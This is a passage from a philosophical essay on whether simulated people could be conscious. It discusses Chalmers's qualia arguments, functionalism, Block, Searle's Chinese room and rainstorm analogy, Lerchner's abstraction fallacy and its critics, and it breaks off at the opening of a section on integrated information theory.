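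Mogensen's own objection is to premise 3, that experience must either stop suddenly or fade. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace the neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose bronze is gradually replaced with gold. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is a bronze statue, but it is never a statue of anyone else. Similarly, Joe never has a dull experience, but there is no fact about whether he has the original vivid one or none.

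Mogensen's reply requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also requires that no part of an experience can be lost while the rest remains. Otherwise the surgeon could start with the neurons for vision and leave Joe blind without his noticing, and Chalmers could repeat his argument. The reply is useful to someone who already thinks experience is a kind of brain activity, but it gives no reason to think so.

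### A switch between red and blue

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where the original person sees red. Chalmers's *dancing qualia* argument is meant to rule this out:

1. Suppose that two systems with the same functional organisation have different experiences. One has neurons and sees red, and the other has chips and sees blue.
2. Somewhere in the series between them are two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.
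3. A surgeon could give one of these systems a backup copy of that tenth, made from the other's materials, and a switch to change between them.
4. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience back and forth.
5. The person's functional organisation would stay the same, so the person would notice nothing.
6. A rational person who is paying attention would notice such a big change.
7. So the two systems don't have different experiences.

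*Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel 2010) rejects premise 6. Schwitzgebel doesn't find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before. Chalmers originally thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but according to Mogensen he has since changed his mind.

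Chalmers admits that the argument has small gaps. It doesn't rule out a swap between two very similar shades of red, because people can't always notice such small differences. It also leaves open whether a system that ran much faster or slower would have different experiences, though he thinks it would be odd if speed alone mattered.

There may be real people whose reds and greens are swapped. In an interview on the podcast Mindscape, Block describes pseudonormal vision, a condition that the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin drew attention to. Some people inherit two genetic defects that together swap the pigments in two kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the eye. They behave much like everybody else and wouldn't know that they had the condition. But they aren't a counterexample to Chalmers, because light of a given colour affects different cells in their eyes than in other people's, so their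 functional organisation is different.

Both of Chalmers's arguments depend on the idea that people don't make enormous mistakes about their own experience. The evidence for this comes from people with ordinary neurons, in whom a big change in experience goes along with a change in brain function. Nobody has observed the brain's material change while its function stayed the same. Performing the operation wouldn't help much, because the patient would report that nothing had changed whether or not Chalmers was right. So the arguments show that denying feeling to Robot has a strange consequence, but critics willing to accept it can keep their position.

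### From a chip brain to a simulated world

Robot still has a real body and goes to real basketball games. The simulated mother has neither a body nor surroundings outside the computer, so functionalists need some further steps to get to her. One way is to start with a biological woman and change things in this order:

1. A laboratory disconnects her brain from her body and connects it to a simulated body in a simulated town. She is now a visitor.
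2. A surgeon replaces her neurons with chips, one by one.
3. A single computer takes over the work of all the chips, and also runs the body and the town. She is now an inhabitant.

The first step shouldn't remove her feelings if her brain receives the same signals as before. The second is Chalmers's replacement argument. For the third, he imagines tiny people who do the work of the neurons and gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records, until one person does everything. He thinks the system still has experiences if the records affect one another as the neurons did. But it is an open question whether the numbers in an ordinary computer's memory affect one another in the right way, and Kanai and Ma's theorem applies only if they do.

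The computer must also simulate how the brain and body affect each other. In the laboratory, real blood feeds the woman's brain, and hormones in that blood can alter her mood. An inhabitant has no real blood, so the program must calculate how blood sugar, hormones and tiredness would affect her neurons, and how her neurons would affect her heart and stomach. Kanai and Ma include the boundary between agent, body and world in the organisation that a simulation must reproduce. The timing of events must also be right, but only relative to other events in the simulation. If the computer takes a week to calculate one afternoon, the mother and the clocks in her town slow down by the same amount.

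Suppose the mother hasn't eaten since the birth. The variable for her blood sugar falls, and her simulated stomach sends signals to her simulated brain. She becomes irritable, thinks about soup, and stops wanting it after eating two bowls. Functionalists think hunger is whatever state is caused by a lack of food and makes someone seek it. For her, the relevant food is the kind that feeds her simulated body, so they can say her hunger is real even though the soup is simulated and the computer doesn't need any. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* concedes that simulated regulation of the body isn't physically the same as biological regulation, but argues that it may still perform a similar function.

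The same goes for touch. A person who has lost an arm can still feel something brushing the missing hand, so the feeling doesn't require a real hand at that moment. For a functionalist, whether a touch is felt depends on what the touch signal goes on to do. In the 2016 experiment with the Tokyo foetus, touch signals changed the strength of connections in the cortex but had no effect on movement, so a functionalist has little reason to say the foetus felt them. When her husband strokes the simulated mother's arm, she notices it, recognises his hand, and feels comforted or pulls away, which is much closer to what touch does in people.

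### Which functions matter

Functionalists disagree about how much of a brain's organisation matters. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, distinguishes two main camps. One camp, the *input-output functionalists*, includes David Lewis and David Armstrong. They think any system with the same inputs and outputs as your brain has the same mental states, whatever goes on in between. Pelczar defends a version of this view. An input-output functionalist has to accept that even a lookup table would have a mind if it controlled a human body as a brain does.

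*Mainstream functionalists* think that the processing in between matters too, so they can deny that the table has a mind. Pelczar places Putnam's early work, William Lycan and Chalmers in this camp. Putnam was then also a computational functionalist, but a functionalist doesn't have to be one, because the important functions might include something that no digital computer does. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* points out that non-computational functionalists could still accept conscious machines, and reports that about a third of surveyed philosophers accept functionalism.

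Finer-grained functionalists think the relevant functions extend below the level of whole neurons firing. The philosopher Rosa Cao defends such a view in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), quoting Lycan's remark that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain". If the description is detailed enough, perhaps only something very like a neuron can satisfy it.

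*Illusionists* deny that experience is anything beyond functions and dispositions of this sort. Keith Frankish introduced the name, and Daniel Dennett accepted it for his own view. They accept that people grieve, but deny that grief has a private, indescribable inner quality in addition to everything it makes people think, say and do. *Illusionism and functionalism* (2024) notes that stories about zombies and swapped colours need qualities that a person can know they have but nobody else could detect. Illusionists think that no such qualities exist and that the brain only represents itself as having them.

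If a simulated mother has all the same dispositions as a real one, including the disposition to insist that her grief is more than a disposition, then for an illusionist there is no further question about whether she really feels it. Illusionism is therefore the easiest way to argue that simulated inhabitants could be sentient, though many people find it the hardest to believe. Block says that personal experience plainly shows it to be false, but he allows that this might be his own failing.

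### What a simulation would need

Several scientific theories specify which functions distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. Specialised systems do most of the brain's work separately. According to *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed for the brain, information becomes conscious when it is available to all of these systems at once. For a simulated mother to be conscious of the doctor's news, the news would have to reach the systems that handle her memory, plans, speech and decisions. Kanai and Ma suggest disrupting the supposed workspace to test whether the specialised systems lose access to the information. Mogensen quotes Dehaene's view that there is "no reason why" simulations of the right cortical architecture would not be conscious.

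According to *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious when the person also has another state that represents it. Block traces the idea to John Locke and to Armstrong, and its best-known recent defender is David Rosenthal. To feel sad consciously, the simulated mother would need both the sadness and a state that represents her as sad. Block objects that young infants and animals are probably conscious without being self-aware in this way. If the theory is right, a foetus, simulated or biological, probably feels nothing.

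*Recurrent processing theory*, which Victor Lamme developed mainly for vision, requires less. Signals from the eyes first pass forwards through the brain's visual areas, and experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. A foetus could in principle have such loops in its sensory areas long before it could think about itself. The simulation would need the loops too, so Kanai and Ma's unfolded circuit wouldn't qualify.

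These requirements give functionalists a principled reason to deny sentience to a coarse simulation. The scripted father has no workspace, no state that represents his sadness, and no sensory loops. The programmers could add a grief score from 0 to 10, but if it only changes how often he cries, it plays a tiny part of the role grief plays in people. The Tokyo foetus has far more going on inside it, but it makes no decisions, and nothing in its body uses what its cortex computes.

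*Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that much of the computation in an ordinary brain is unconscious, and that it is unclear why some levels of it feel like something and others don't. A large amount of neural computation therefore isn't enough to show that somebody feels something. If a complete simulation reproduces everything that an adult brain does, we don't have to choose among the theories, because it includes the workspace, the loops and the self-monitoring, whichever of them turns out to matter.

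### A nation with radios

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block accused functionalists of "liberalism", by which he meant attributing minds to things that lack them. Functionalists had made the same complaint about behaviourists, who considered only behaviour. In Block's best-known example, the people of China each do the job of one part of a brain, signalling to one another by two-way radio and together controlling an artificial body. Suppose they follow the organisation of a grieving mother's brain. The body weeps, but it seems bizarre that the nation itself, as distinct from the people in it, should feel grief.

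Chalmers replies that it would seem just as bizarre for 100 billion neurons to produce feeling, if we didn't already know that they do. He also extends the replacement argument to this case. If a surgeon replaced Joe's neurons one at a time with people who have radios, the same questions about him would arise. This is a fair reply to anyone whose only objection is that the example is strange.

The nation also isn't as good a copy of a brain as it seems. If a person with a radio needs a second to do what the model neuron in the worked example did in 5 milliseconds, the nation runs 200 times too slowly, and a minute of grief takes over three hours. The artificial body couldn't hold a conversation or catch a falling cup. Cao makes a related complaint about other famous examples, including a mind made of an ant colony. She thinks philosophers are wrong to describe these things as having the right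 organisation, because they could never have it. If the nation also ran the mother's whole world, everything around her would slow down equally, and the objection about speed would disappear.

### Neurons that do too much

Cao's more general objection to replacing neurons is that they do many things besides sending electrical signals to one another. They respond to gases such as nitric oxide, which can reach them from blood vessels without a synapse. They exchange signals with the brain's other cells, the glia. ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, also acts as a signal between them. A neuron also changes itself as it works, so a chip that copied only its present responses would soon respond differently from the original. Because information processing and metabolism overlap so much, Cao thinks that far fewer materials could do a neuron's job than philosophers have assumed.

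Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. Functional similarity is always a matter of degree, and a chip that responds even a millisecond late has done something slightly different. These small differences add up as the surgeon replaces more neurons. So Cao and Godfrey-Smith reject premise 2 of the fading qualia argument, that every system in the series has the same functional organisation. Seth's doubt that brains work in discrete steps, like digital computers, supports the same conclusion.

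Chalmers replies that a replacement neuron only has to be precise enough to stay within the normal range of variation, because brains are noisy and the same neuron wouldn't respond exactly the same way twice. Godfrey-Smith answers that a neuron's activity also changes how it will respond later. A chip could stay within the normal range on each occasion and still gradually come to respond differently than the living cell would have.

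That is a good objection to the claim that Robot would be *exactly* like the original person, but it less clearly bears on whether Robot feels anything. Two sisters' brains differ by far more than a few milliseconds in timing, and nobody concludes that only one of them can grieve. Chalmers also points out that his principle applies only to systems with the same organisation. If no chip could replace a neuron, the principle could still be true, but it wouldn't apply to chips.

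The simulated world is in some ways an easier case than the surgery. A chip in a living brain has to fit into a tiny space and keep up with the cells around it. A simulated neuron has neither problem, because the programmers can add variables for nitric oxide, glia and ATP, and let the whole world run slowly. The simulation might still need too much computing to be practical. Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond already takes a huge amount of computing, and some simulations may be physically impossible with the time and space available. But if somebody did build the simulation, a finer-grained functionalist would have to find something that the simulated neurons still failed to do. One candidate is metabolism, if representing the use of energy doesn't count as using it.

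### Block's meat machines

Block returned to the subject in "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", published online in 2025 and in print in 2026. In the Mindscape interview he explains the argument by distinguishing *roles* from *realizers*. The role is what a system computes, and the realizer is whatever does the computing. Relays and gears can both add numbers, and it doesn't matter which is used, but consciousness might depend on the realizer. Cao thinks biology matters because of the functions it performs, whereas Block thinks it might matter even if something else performed all the same functions.

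Block doesn't insist on any particular material; he thinks neurons might use different ions, or perhaps even silicon, as long as the mechanisms were similar. The mechanism he has stressed most is the way brains keep turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back. In a 2022 comment that Pelczar quotes, he argued that the only systems we are sure are sentient all work like this, and that it would be foolish to dismiss the fact.

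These systems combine electrical and chemical signalling, but they also have the functional organisation of brains, so we can't tell from them which of the two produces feeling. Godfrey-Smith, who is sympathetic to Block, adds that the combination has an ordinary engineering reason, since electrical signals are fast and chemical synapses are easy to modify when an animal learns. He doesn't yet see how switching between them would help to explain experience.

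A functionalist can also question the distinction. *Does consciousness require biology?* argues that any realiser fills a role of its own. For example, the release of a chemical at a synapse realises the role of passing on a signal, but it also has its own causes and effects, which a more detailed simulation could include. Block answers that a computer could carry out all the computations that describe water freezing without any ice forming. He accepts that a computer carrying out the computations involved in reasoning may really be reasoning, but says nobody knows whether consciousness is like reasoning or like freezing.

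Schwitzgebel also argues in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that anyone who allows that consciousness could occur in some unfamiliar materials must explain why chips are too different. He adds that if consciousness depends only on what physically realizes the mind's functions, two mothers could be alike in every psychologically important way while only one of them felt her loss, which would make consciousness strangely unimportant to psychology.

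Block can accept this consequence, because he distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from *access consciousness*, the availability of information for thinking, deciding and speaking. He thinks a machine could have access consciousness and feel nothing. A simulated mother might then remember the doctor's words, plan the funeral and describe her grief in detail without feeling any. But Block says he has no really strong evidence for a biological requirement for feeling, which he considers about as plausible as computational functionalism.

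## The argument that running a program is not enough

In 1980 John Searle argued that no computer understands anything merely because it runs the right program. He reasoned that someone can go through the steps of a task without knowing what the task is about. A student, for example, can pass a physics exam by memorising formulas. Functionalists, by contrast, expect the simulated mother to feel grief because the computer goes through the same steps as a grieving brain.

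### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room with a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese characters, and he looks up which characters to send back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker.

Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university course notes, divides his argument into steps:

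1. Programs are *syntactic*, which means that they consist of rules about the form of symbols.
2. Minds have *semantics*, which means that their thoughts are about something.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So no program is sufficient for a mind.

Searle uses the room to illustrate step 3. According to the notes, this step is a logical truth because the same symbols and rules fit any number of meanings.

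The argument is about understanding, and a foetus could presumably feel a prod without understanding anything. So even if the simulated mother doesn't know what the doctor's words mean, it takes a further argument to show that nobody in the simulation feels anything.

One early reply to Searle concerns the kind of program that would run a simulated infant. Suppose the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain instead of following rules for conversation. Searle found this a strange suggestion from defenders of AI. The University of St Andrews' *Objections and Responses* notes that the suggestion seems to abandon AI, since AI researchers had hoped to explain the mind without first learning how the brain works.

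Searle then changes the room so that he turns valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in the speaker's brain. When he has turned the right valves, a correct Chinese answer comes out at the far end. He still understands no Chinese, and he thinks it's obvious that the pipes don't either. In his view, the program copies the pattern of the neurons' firing but leaves out what matters, the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

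Searle could do the same for the Tokyo foetus with a pencil. If he took ten seconds to calculate each new voltage, one simulated second would take him more than 800 years, even if somebody else handled the synapses. The foetus might have begun to kick by the end of that second, but Searle would have felt nothing that a kicking foetus might feel.

Searle considers the brain a machine, and he says that another machine with the same causal powers could think too. He isn't a dualist, and he treats it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for thoughts about things. But he argues that a program, which can run on paper or plumbing, doesn't guarantee those causal powers.

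### The man and the mother

According to the *systems reply*, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Daniel Dennett, who had defended the systems reply with Douglas Hofstadter, quotes a letter from Searle in The New York Review of Books. Searle insists that a man with bits of paper is no different from the man alone, because paper adds nothing to his brain's powers. Dennett says this misunderstands the reply, since nobody claims that the larger system gives the man himself special powers. He also points out that a few slips of paper poorly represent the imagined program, which would be many orders of magnitude grander than anything yet written.

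The systems reply works especially well for the simulated mother. If Searle does the calculations that simulate her brain, he is acting as the processor, and functionalists expect the mother to grieve, not the processor. His own feelings are no evidence about hers, even if he has memorised her entire program and runs it in his head. It would be very odd for two people to share one head when only one of them had lost a child, but Searle needs a better reason than oddness to rule it out.

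Neither the Chinese room nor the systems reply settles whether the mother feels anything. The systems reply shows only that Searle was wrong to look for understanding in the man in the room rather than in the whole system.

### Rain, chess and grief

Searle's other argument takes one sentence. He remarks that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn the neighbourhood down, or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. In a later version, which Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI*, quotes, he applies this directly to consciousness. The full argument seems to be:

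1. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.
2. A simulation of a conscious mind is related to consciousness in the same way as a simulation of a rainstorm is related to rain.
3. So a simulation of a conscious mind isn't conscious.

The first premise is true, so the dispute is entirely about the second. Reichert finds two ways to read the comparison. If "simulation of consciousness" means fake consciousness, then it is by definition not real, but functionalists never said that fake consciousness was real. If it means a simulation of a brain, then the simulated brain isn't a brain, but it doesn't follow that it isn't conscious unless only brains can be conscious.

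The argument would work if simulations never had the properties they simulated. But the father's adding up of the funeral bill was a real addition, and the day of the funeral offers more examples on both sides:

| In the simulated world | In the computer room |
|---|---|
| It rains on the mourners | Nothing gets wet |
| The mother digests a bowl of soup | No food breaks down |
| A tree makes glucose from sunlight | No glucose forms |
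| The father adds up the bill | The machine does a real addition |
| Two uncles play chess | There is a real sequence of legal moves, which a chess player could study |
| An aunt writes a letter | There is a real text, which anyone could print and read |
| The father pays the undertaker | Nobody in the room is any richer |

Chandaria and colleagues argue that a programmer simulates something by extracting its mathematical relationships and leaving the material behind. Addition survives this process because it consists of such relationships, but a tikka masala, to use their example, does not.

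They also count digital currency as real currency. The balances on a bank's computer are real currency, but only because people accept them as money. The father's payment is also digital, but no undertaker outside the simulation would accept it. Pain doesn't depend on anyone's acceptance, so money is a poor analogy for it.

Grief has parts that belong in different rows of the table. The mother's tears are like the rain, since no salt water appears in the computer room. When she works out which relatives to telephone, that is like the addition, because the machine really does it. It is harder to say whether the feeling is more like the rain or the addition, because we know what those are but have no agreed account of what a feeling is. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the simulation argument assumes an answer to this question instead of providing one.

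Reichert points out that the same equations describe a swinging pendulum and a weight bouncing on a spring, so a computer solving them isn't really simulating one rather than the other. This isn't a problem for functionalists, who think the mother's consciousness depends on which computation the machine carries out, not on what the program is about. For them, the fact that somebody designed it to simulate a brain is only a reason to expect that it carries out the right computation.

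It's also unfair to check for wetness only in the computer room. When it rains on the simulated father, the program updates the state of his coat, which gets heavier and takes hours to dry. By the standards of his world, he is wet. Reichert doesn't think this settles much, and he's right. We can say without contradiction that the coat is wet in the simulation and that nothing is wet outside it. But it makes little sense to say that the father is in pain in the simulation while nobody is in pain outside it, because if he feels anything, then somebody really feels it.

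*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes a program that captures all of a storm's structure, though the code never gets wet. The paper compares this with a perfect physical account of the brain, which it argues would still leave out the feeling of pain. But physics can explain rain's wetness by the way water molecules stick to cloth and to one another. The simulated storm is dry because it contains no water. Its dryness is no reason to think that physical explanations leave out a special quality of wetness, so it doesn't support the same claim about pain.

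### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

The rainstorm comparison doesn't explain *why* computation should be on the same side as simulated rain. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to supply the explanation. He works at Google DeepMind, though the paper gives his own view and not the company's. He thinks the mistake is to treat computation as something that happens in matter, when it is really a way of describing matter. His argument, in outline, is this:

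1. Physical states change continuously. They amount to a computation only when someone sorts them into a finite set of symbols.
2. Sorting requires concepts, and only a being that already has experiences can have concepts.
3. So every computation depends on somebody's experience.
4. Computation can't produce the thing that it depends on.
5. So computation can't produce experience.

Lerchner calls the being who does the sorting a *mapmaker*. He accepts that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage by itself, which he calls *discretization*. He distinguishes this from *alphabetization*, assigning the stable states to a set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change in a circuit, but it doesn't change the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. Lerchner concludes that the computation follows the mapmaker's rules and not the physics.

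Like Putnam, he adds that one physical process fits many computations. Suppose a device steps through 1, 3, 2 and 4 volts. These voltages could represent the notes C, E, D and F, or the price of a share on four successive days, and nothing about them makes either interpretation the correct one.

For the second premise, Lerchner says people get the concept of red by seeing many red things and extracting what the experiences have in common. A computer can also sort pictures into groups, one of which might contain all the red ones. He says this is only statistical compression, because there's no experience of red to hold the group together.

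Lerchner therefore reverses the functionalist order, in which physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. He thinks that physics gives rise to consciousness, and that conscious beings then form concepts and use them to describe some physical processes as computations.

### Does anything happen because it hurts?

Lerchner also argues that computers have only what he calls *vehicle causality*, in which the physical state that carries a symbol does the causing. When the simulated father touches a hot pan and pulls his hand away, a logic gate somewhere in the computer switches because a voltage has crossed a threshold. In *content causality*, what the state stands for would do the causing, and the gate would switch because the pan hurt. But in a computer, the chips would do exactly the same thing if the numbers stood for share prices or for nothing.

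That's true of the gate, but something similar is true of a neuron in a real father's spinal cord, which fires because its voltage crosses a threshold, regardless of what its firing has to do with pans. If this argument shows that pain does nothing in the computer, it seems to show that pain does nothing in people either.

Lerchner gives the usual physicalist answer, that a person's experience is itself a physical process with physical effects. Functionalists can likewise say that the simulated father's pain is a large pattern of physical activity in the chips, and that this pattern causes the hand to move. Lerchner would deny that such a pattern could be a pain. But the distinction between vehicles and contents doesn't show that it isn't one, so he has to rely on the rest of his argument.

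Lerchner doesn't require a conscious being to be biologically alive. In his view, a synthetic system could be conscious if it had the right physical dynamics, but its consciousness would come from its physical makeup, never from the program it ran. If a machine running the simulated mother had any experience, it would be one the hardware had regardless of the simulation. Lerchner mentions self-maintenance and energy regulation as processes that other researchers have linked to experience, but he doesn't say which dynamics are required.

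He uses the example of a mechanical heart to explain why he thinks function isn't enough. A natural heart pumps blood, but it also releases hormones and exchanges signals with the nervous system, while a mechanical one does only the job its designers chose to copy. The example is a good warning about simulations that leave things out, but a mechanical heart does pump blood. If feeling corresponded to pumping, an artificial brain could feel while lacking much else that a natural brain does.

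### The precedents and the mechanists

Bishop and Nasuto agree with Lerchner but think most of his argument is old. Alfred Korzybski wrote in 1933 that the map is not the territory. Luciano Floridi later argued that we can describe any complex system at several levels, each of which leaves something out. Floridi meant this as advice about method, but Lerchner turns it into a claim about what exists.

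Another precedent is a 1986 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who thought that what a computer does depends on how people use it. They describe programs whose memory contents unexpectedly formed regular patterns when displayed on a screen. An observer might say that such a program was "drawing a circle", although no programmer had thought about circles. Bishop gives a similar example of a chess program that controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. He and Nasuto conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from its use.

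These examples can support the opposite conclusion. If the dots on the screen lay at equal distances from a centre, they did so before anybody noticed. The light show might not count as a game of chess, since nobody is trying to win, but its colours would still change according to the rules of chess, and a patient visitor could work those rules out. People's purposes may determine whether we call something a game, but not which states lead to which.

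This is roughly the position of the *mechanistic* account of computation, which Gualtiero Piccinini and others have developed. The philosopher Dewhurst explains that, on this account, a computer consists of processors that handle strings of digits. Two digits are of the same type if every processor of a given type treats them the same way. Voltages of 4.9 and 5.1 are the same digit because the next circuit responds identically to both, and nobody has to interpret them. In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo defends a version in which the parts of the mechanism also have functions, and argues that all views on which computation depends on an observer have serious shortcomings.

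Bishop and Nasuto call the mechanistic account an important advance, but they don't think it escapes Lerchner's problem. They have three main reasons.

The argument starts from the idea that two different machines can perform the same computation. The computation they share can't be either machine, so it must be an abstract type. A mechanist can set stricter conditions on which machines belong to the type, but somebody still has to decide them.

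Mechanists also require each part of a computational model to correspond to a part of the real mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto reply that this only makes the model an accurate map, since a model can match a mechanism very closely and still be a description of it.

The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski has suggested that natural selection could replace the interpreter, since it gives the parts of a brain their functions without anyone assigning them. Bishop and Nasuto accept that this narrows the possible descriptions but deny that it leaves only one, because evolution selects mechanisms that help an animal survive, and several computational descriptions may fit the same mechanism.

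Bishop and Nasuto's first reason, if sound, would apply to far more than programs. Two storms also have something in common, and meteorologists have to decide which weather systems count as storms, but we don't conclude that storms need meteorologists. An oak and an octopus are both alive, so being alive is an abstract type in the same sense. The reason would therefore also count against Bishop and Nasuto's own view that consciousness depends on a kind of living organisation.

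Bishop and Nasuto answer that each *instance* of consciousness is identical to some physical process, perhaps a different kind in different creatures. They don't identify consciousness in general with any type of process. A weather model isn't a storm, however detailed it becomes, because it isn't the relevant physical process. But a functionalist can agree that each instance of grief is a physical process and add that the simulated mother's grief is a process in the chips. To reject this, Bishop and Nasuto need their separate claim that the right process involves metabolism.

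The point about several descriptions is better, but they admit in a footnote that fewer computations fit a logical system as it becomes more complex. Lerchner's four voltages fit countless melodies because no note depends on any other. In a simulated town, changing one number in the doctor's brain changes what he says, what the mother hears, and whether she sits down. To fit the same description, a set of share prices would have to respond to every such change in the same way, and would then have the structure of a town.

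### Needing a mapmaker

Lerchner's third premise is that computation depends on experience. This could mean that nobody can describe a process as a computation without having experiences, which is probably true. It could also mean that the process can't occur without someone who has experiences. Only the second reading would threaten functionalism, and it doesn't follow from the first. Cells, for example, divided for billions of years before anyone had the concepts to describe cell division.

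Lerchner would say that computation is different, because it is only a description. The philosopher Egan argues in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that saying a physical system computes need not confuse a map with its territory. A model attributes properties to a thing, and it is true if the thing has them. We have to be careful about which features of a model to take seriously, just as the colours on a map may stand for mountains or countries, or may only make the map easier to read. But a model that says a system computes can still be literally true.

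Functionalists can accept Lerchner's use of "computation" only for descriptions and still say that experience comes from the physical pattern of causes being described. Bishop and Nasuto quote Kanai's remark that a map needs a mapmaker but a mechanism does not.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), an earlier paper by Kanai and Ma, distinguishes three ways of dividing up a machine's states. An engineer can label them, a scientific theory can support a division, or the machine's own behaviour can settle one. Kanai and Ma think arguments like Lerchner's succeed only against theories that base consciousness on the engineer's labels.

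Bishop and Nasuto object that someone must still decide which patterns of causes matter for consciousness. This confuses discovering a fact with making it true. If Kanai and Ma are right, there is a fact about which patterns matter, even if scientists fail to discover it. The same would be true of metabolism. Bishop and Nasuto's more serious objection is that two systems could share a pattern of causes while only one of them had anything at stake, which leads them back to living things.

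The fourth premise, that computation can't produce what it depends on, has a simpler problem. Even if a computer couldn't exist without a conscious engineer, the experience in dispute is the simulated mother's, not the engineer's. One person's experience can help produce another's without circularity, as happens whenever conscious parents have a child. Lerchner needs the stronger claim that a mere description can't produce anything, so the argument depends on whether computation is a mere description.

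Other responses to Lerchner accept more of what he says. Bishop and Nasuto discuss one from Ron Chrisley, who grants for the sake of argument that running a program isn't enough for consciousness. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix either, because a team also needs a good driver and a pit crew, but a McLaren can still win, and the car can still contribute to the win. Similarly, the right program might be a necessary part of a larger combination that is enough. The simulated mother could then be conscious on suitable hardware, partly because of her program.

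Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical car wins the race, not the label "McLaren", and that "computation" is also just a label for some of the physics. Their reply is fair if they have already shown this about computation. Either way, Chrisley is right that the failure of computational functionalism wouldn't show that conscious machines are impossible, and Bishop and Nasuto accept this.

They also use Ganesh's argument that functionalists can't cite conscious machines as evidence without first assuming that functionalism is true. This is correct, but opponents of functionalism have the same difficulty that Block had with his meat machines, since every clear case of consciousness has both the computation and the biology.

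### Who sorts the parents' states?

The simulated father looks at the last scan and sees that there is no heartbeat. According to Lerchner, this description comes from the programmers, who decided that one block of memory stands for light reaching the father's eyes and another for the voltages in his brain. Without those decisions, Lerchner argues, there would be only changing charges in a chip.

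But the father also sorts what he sees into categories. If the picture were a little brighter or darker, or he were standing further away, his simulated brain would still end up in much the same condition, with the same effects on what he says and does next. His brain groups thousands of different images together as "no heartbeat". The programmers didn't do this for him. If they simulated only neurons, they labelled the voltages but never defined a category for heartbeats, and they might struggle to find that category in his brain afterwards.

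Lerchner would answer that the father only compresses data, like the computer that groups red pictures, and has no concept of a heartbeat because he has no experiences to base it on. The father also does all his sorting in numbers whose format engineers chose. In Lerchner's view, adding a body doesn't help, because a robot's sensors just turn the world into more numbers for its program to handle. The father's eyes don't even turn the world into numbers, because the light that reaches them is already a set of numbers.

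Lerchner's argument dismisses the father's sorting on the grounds that he has no experiences, but his lack of experience was supposed to be the conclusion. Whether he is a mapmaker himself depends on whether he has experiences from which he can form concepts, and the argument can't establish whether he has any.

Lerchner's account of living things makes his argument harder to defend. He says that an organism's metabolism filters its surroundings into discrete states, and that the whole organism is the mapmaker. He denies that the organism chooses how to divide up its surroundings, or that a little reader inside the brain interprets its signals. So he already accepts that a physical process can sort its own states without an outside interpreter. He needs to explain why metabolism can do this and a computer can't, and the claim that computation is only a description doesn't explain it.

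We can test how much depends on the programmers by supposing that they all die, their documentation burns, and the computer keeps running in a sealed room. A century later, two teams of engineers who have never met examine it. They give the memory blocks different names, but by changing values and watching the effects, both teams find a three-dimensional space, bodies that move around in it, and sounds that some bodies make and others respond to. In time both could translate the sounds, and they would learn that two of the bodies had been talking for years about a child. They would have discovered this pattern in the machine, since neither team could have invented it and nobody was left to tell them about it. They would still disagree about whether the two bodies missed the child or only talked as if they did.

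## The argument from physical cause and effect: integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a system's own physical cause-effect structure. A supporter of IIT who opened that sealed room would therefore trace how the chips affect one another, and wouldn't need to translate the two bodies' conversation.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi created integrated information theory (IIT), and he and others have revised it several times. *Integrated information theory* (2026) traces it to the idea that every experience is unified and differs from a vast number of other possible experiences. A brain that produces experience should then combine these two features, and mathematicians can try to measure that combination. They need an algorithm to do so, but IIT doesn't imply that consciousness is itself an algorithm.

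### From experience to physics

IIT starts from experience and then turns to the brain. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) list five *axioms* that they think are true of every conceivable experience. Each axiom has a matching *postulate*, a condition that a physical system must meet to have an experience.

| Axiom | Every experience... | So its physical basis must... |
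|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for whoever has it | affect itself, and not only other things |
| Information | is this one and not another | be in a state that picks out a specific cause and effect |
| Integration | is a whole (nobody sees the left and right of a room separately) | lose something however anyone divides it |
| Exclusion | has a border | consist of a definite set of parts |
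| Composition | has a structure (a hand belongs to a body) | have parts whose causes and effects overlap |

Someone who accepts the middle column can still doubt the last one. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which sets out the theory's current mathematics, says the postulates rest on "inferences to a good explanation". For example, an experience might be unified for some reason other than the wiring of its physical basis.

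### Cutting a loop of two units

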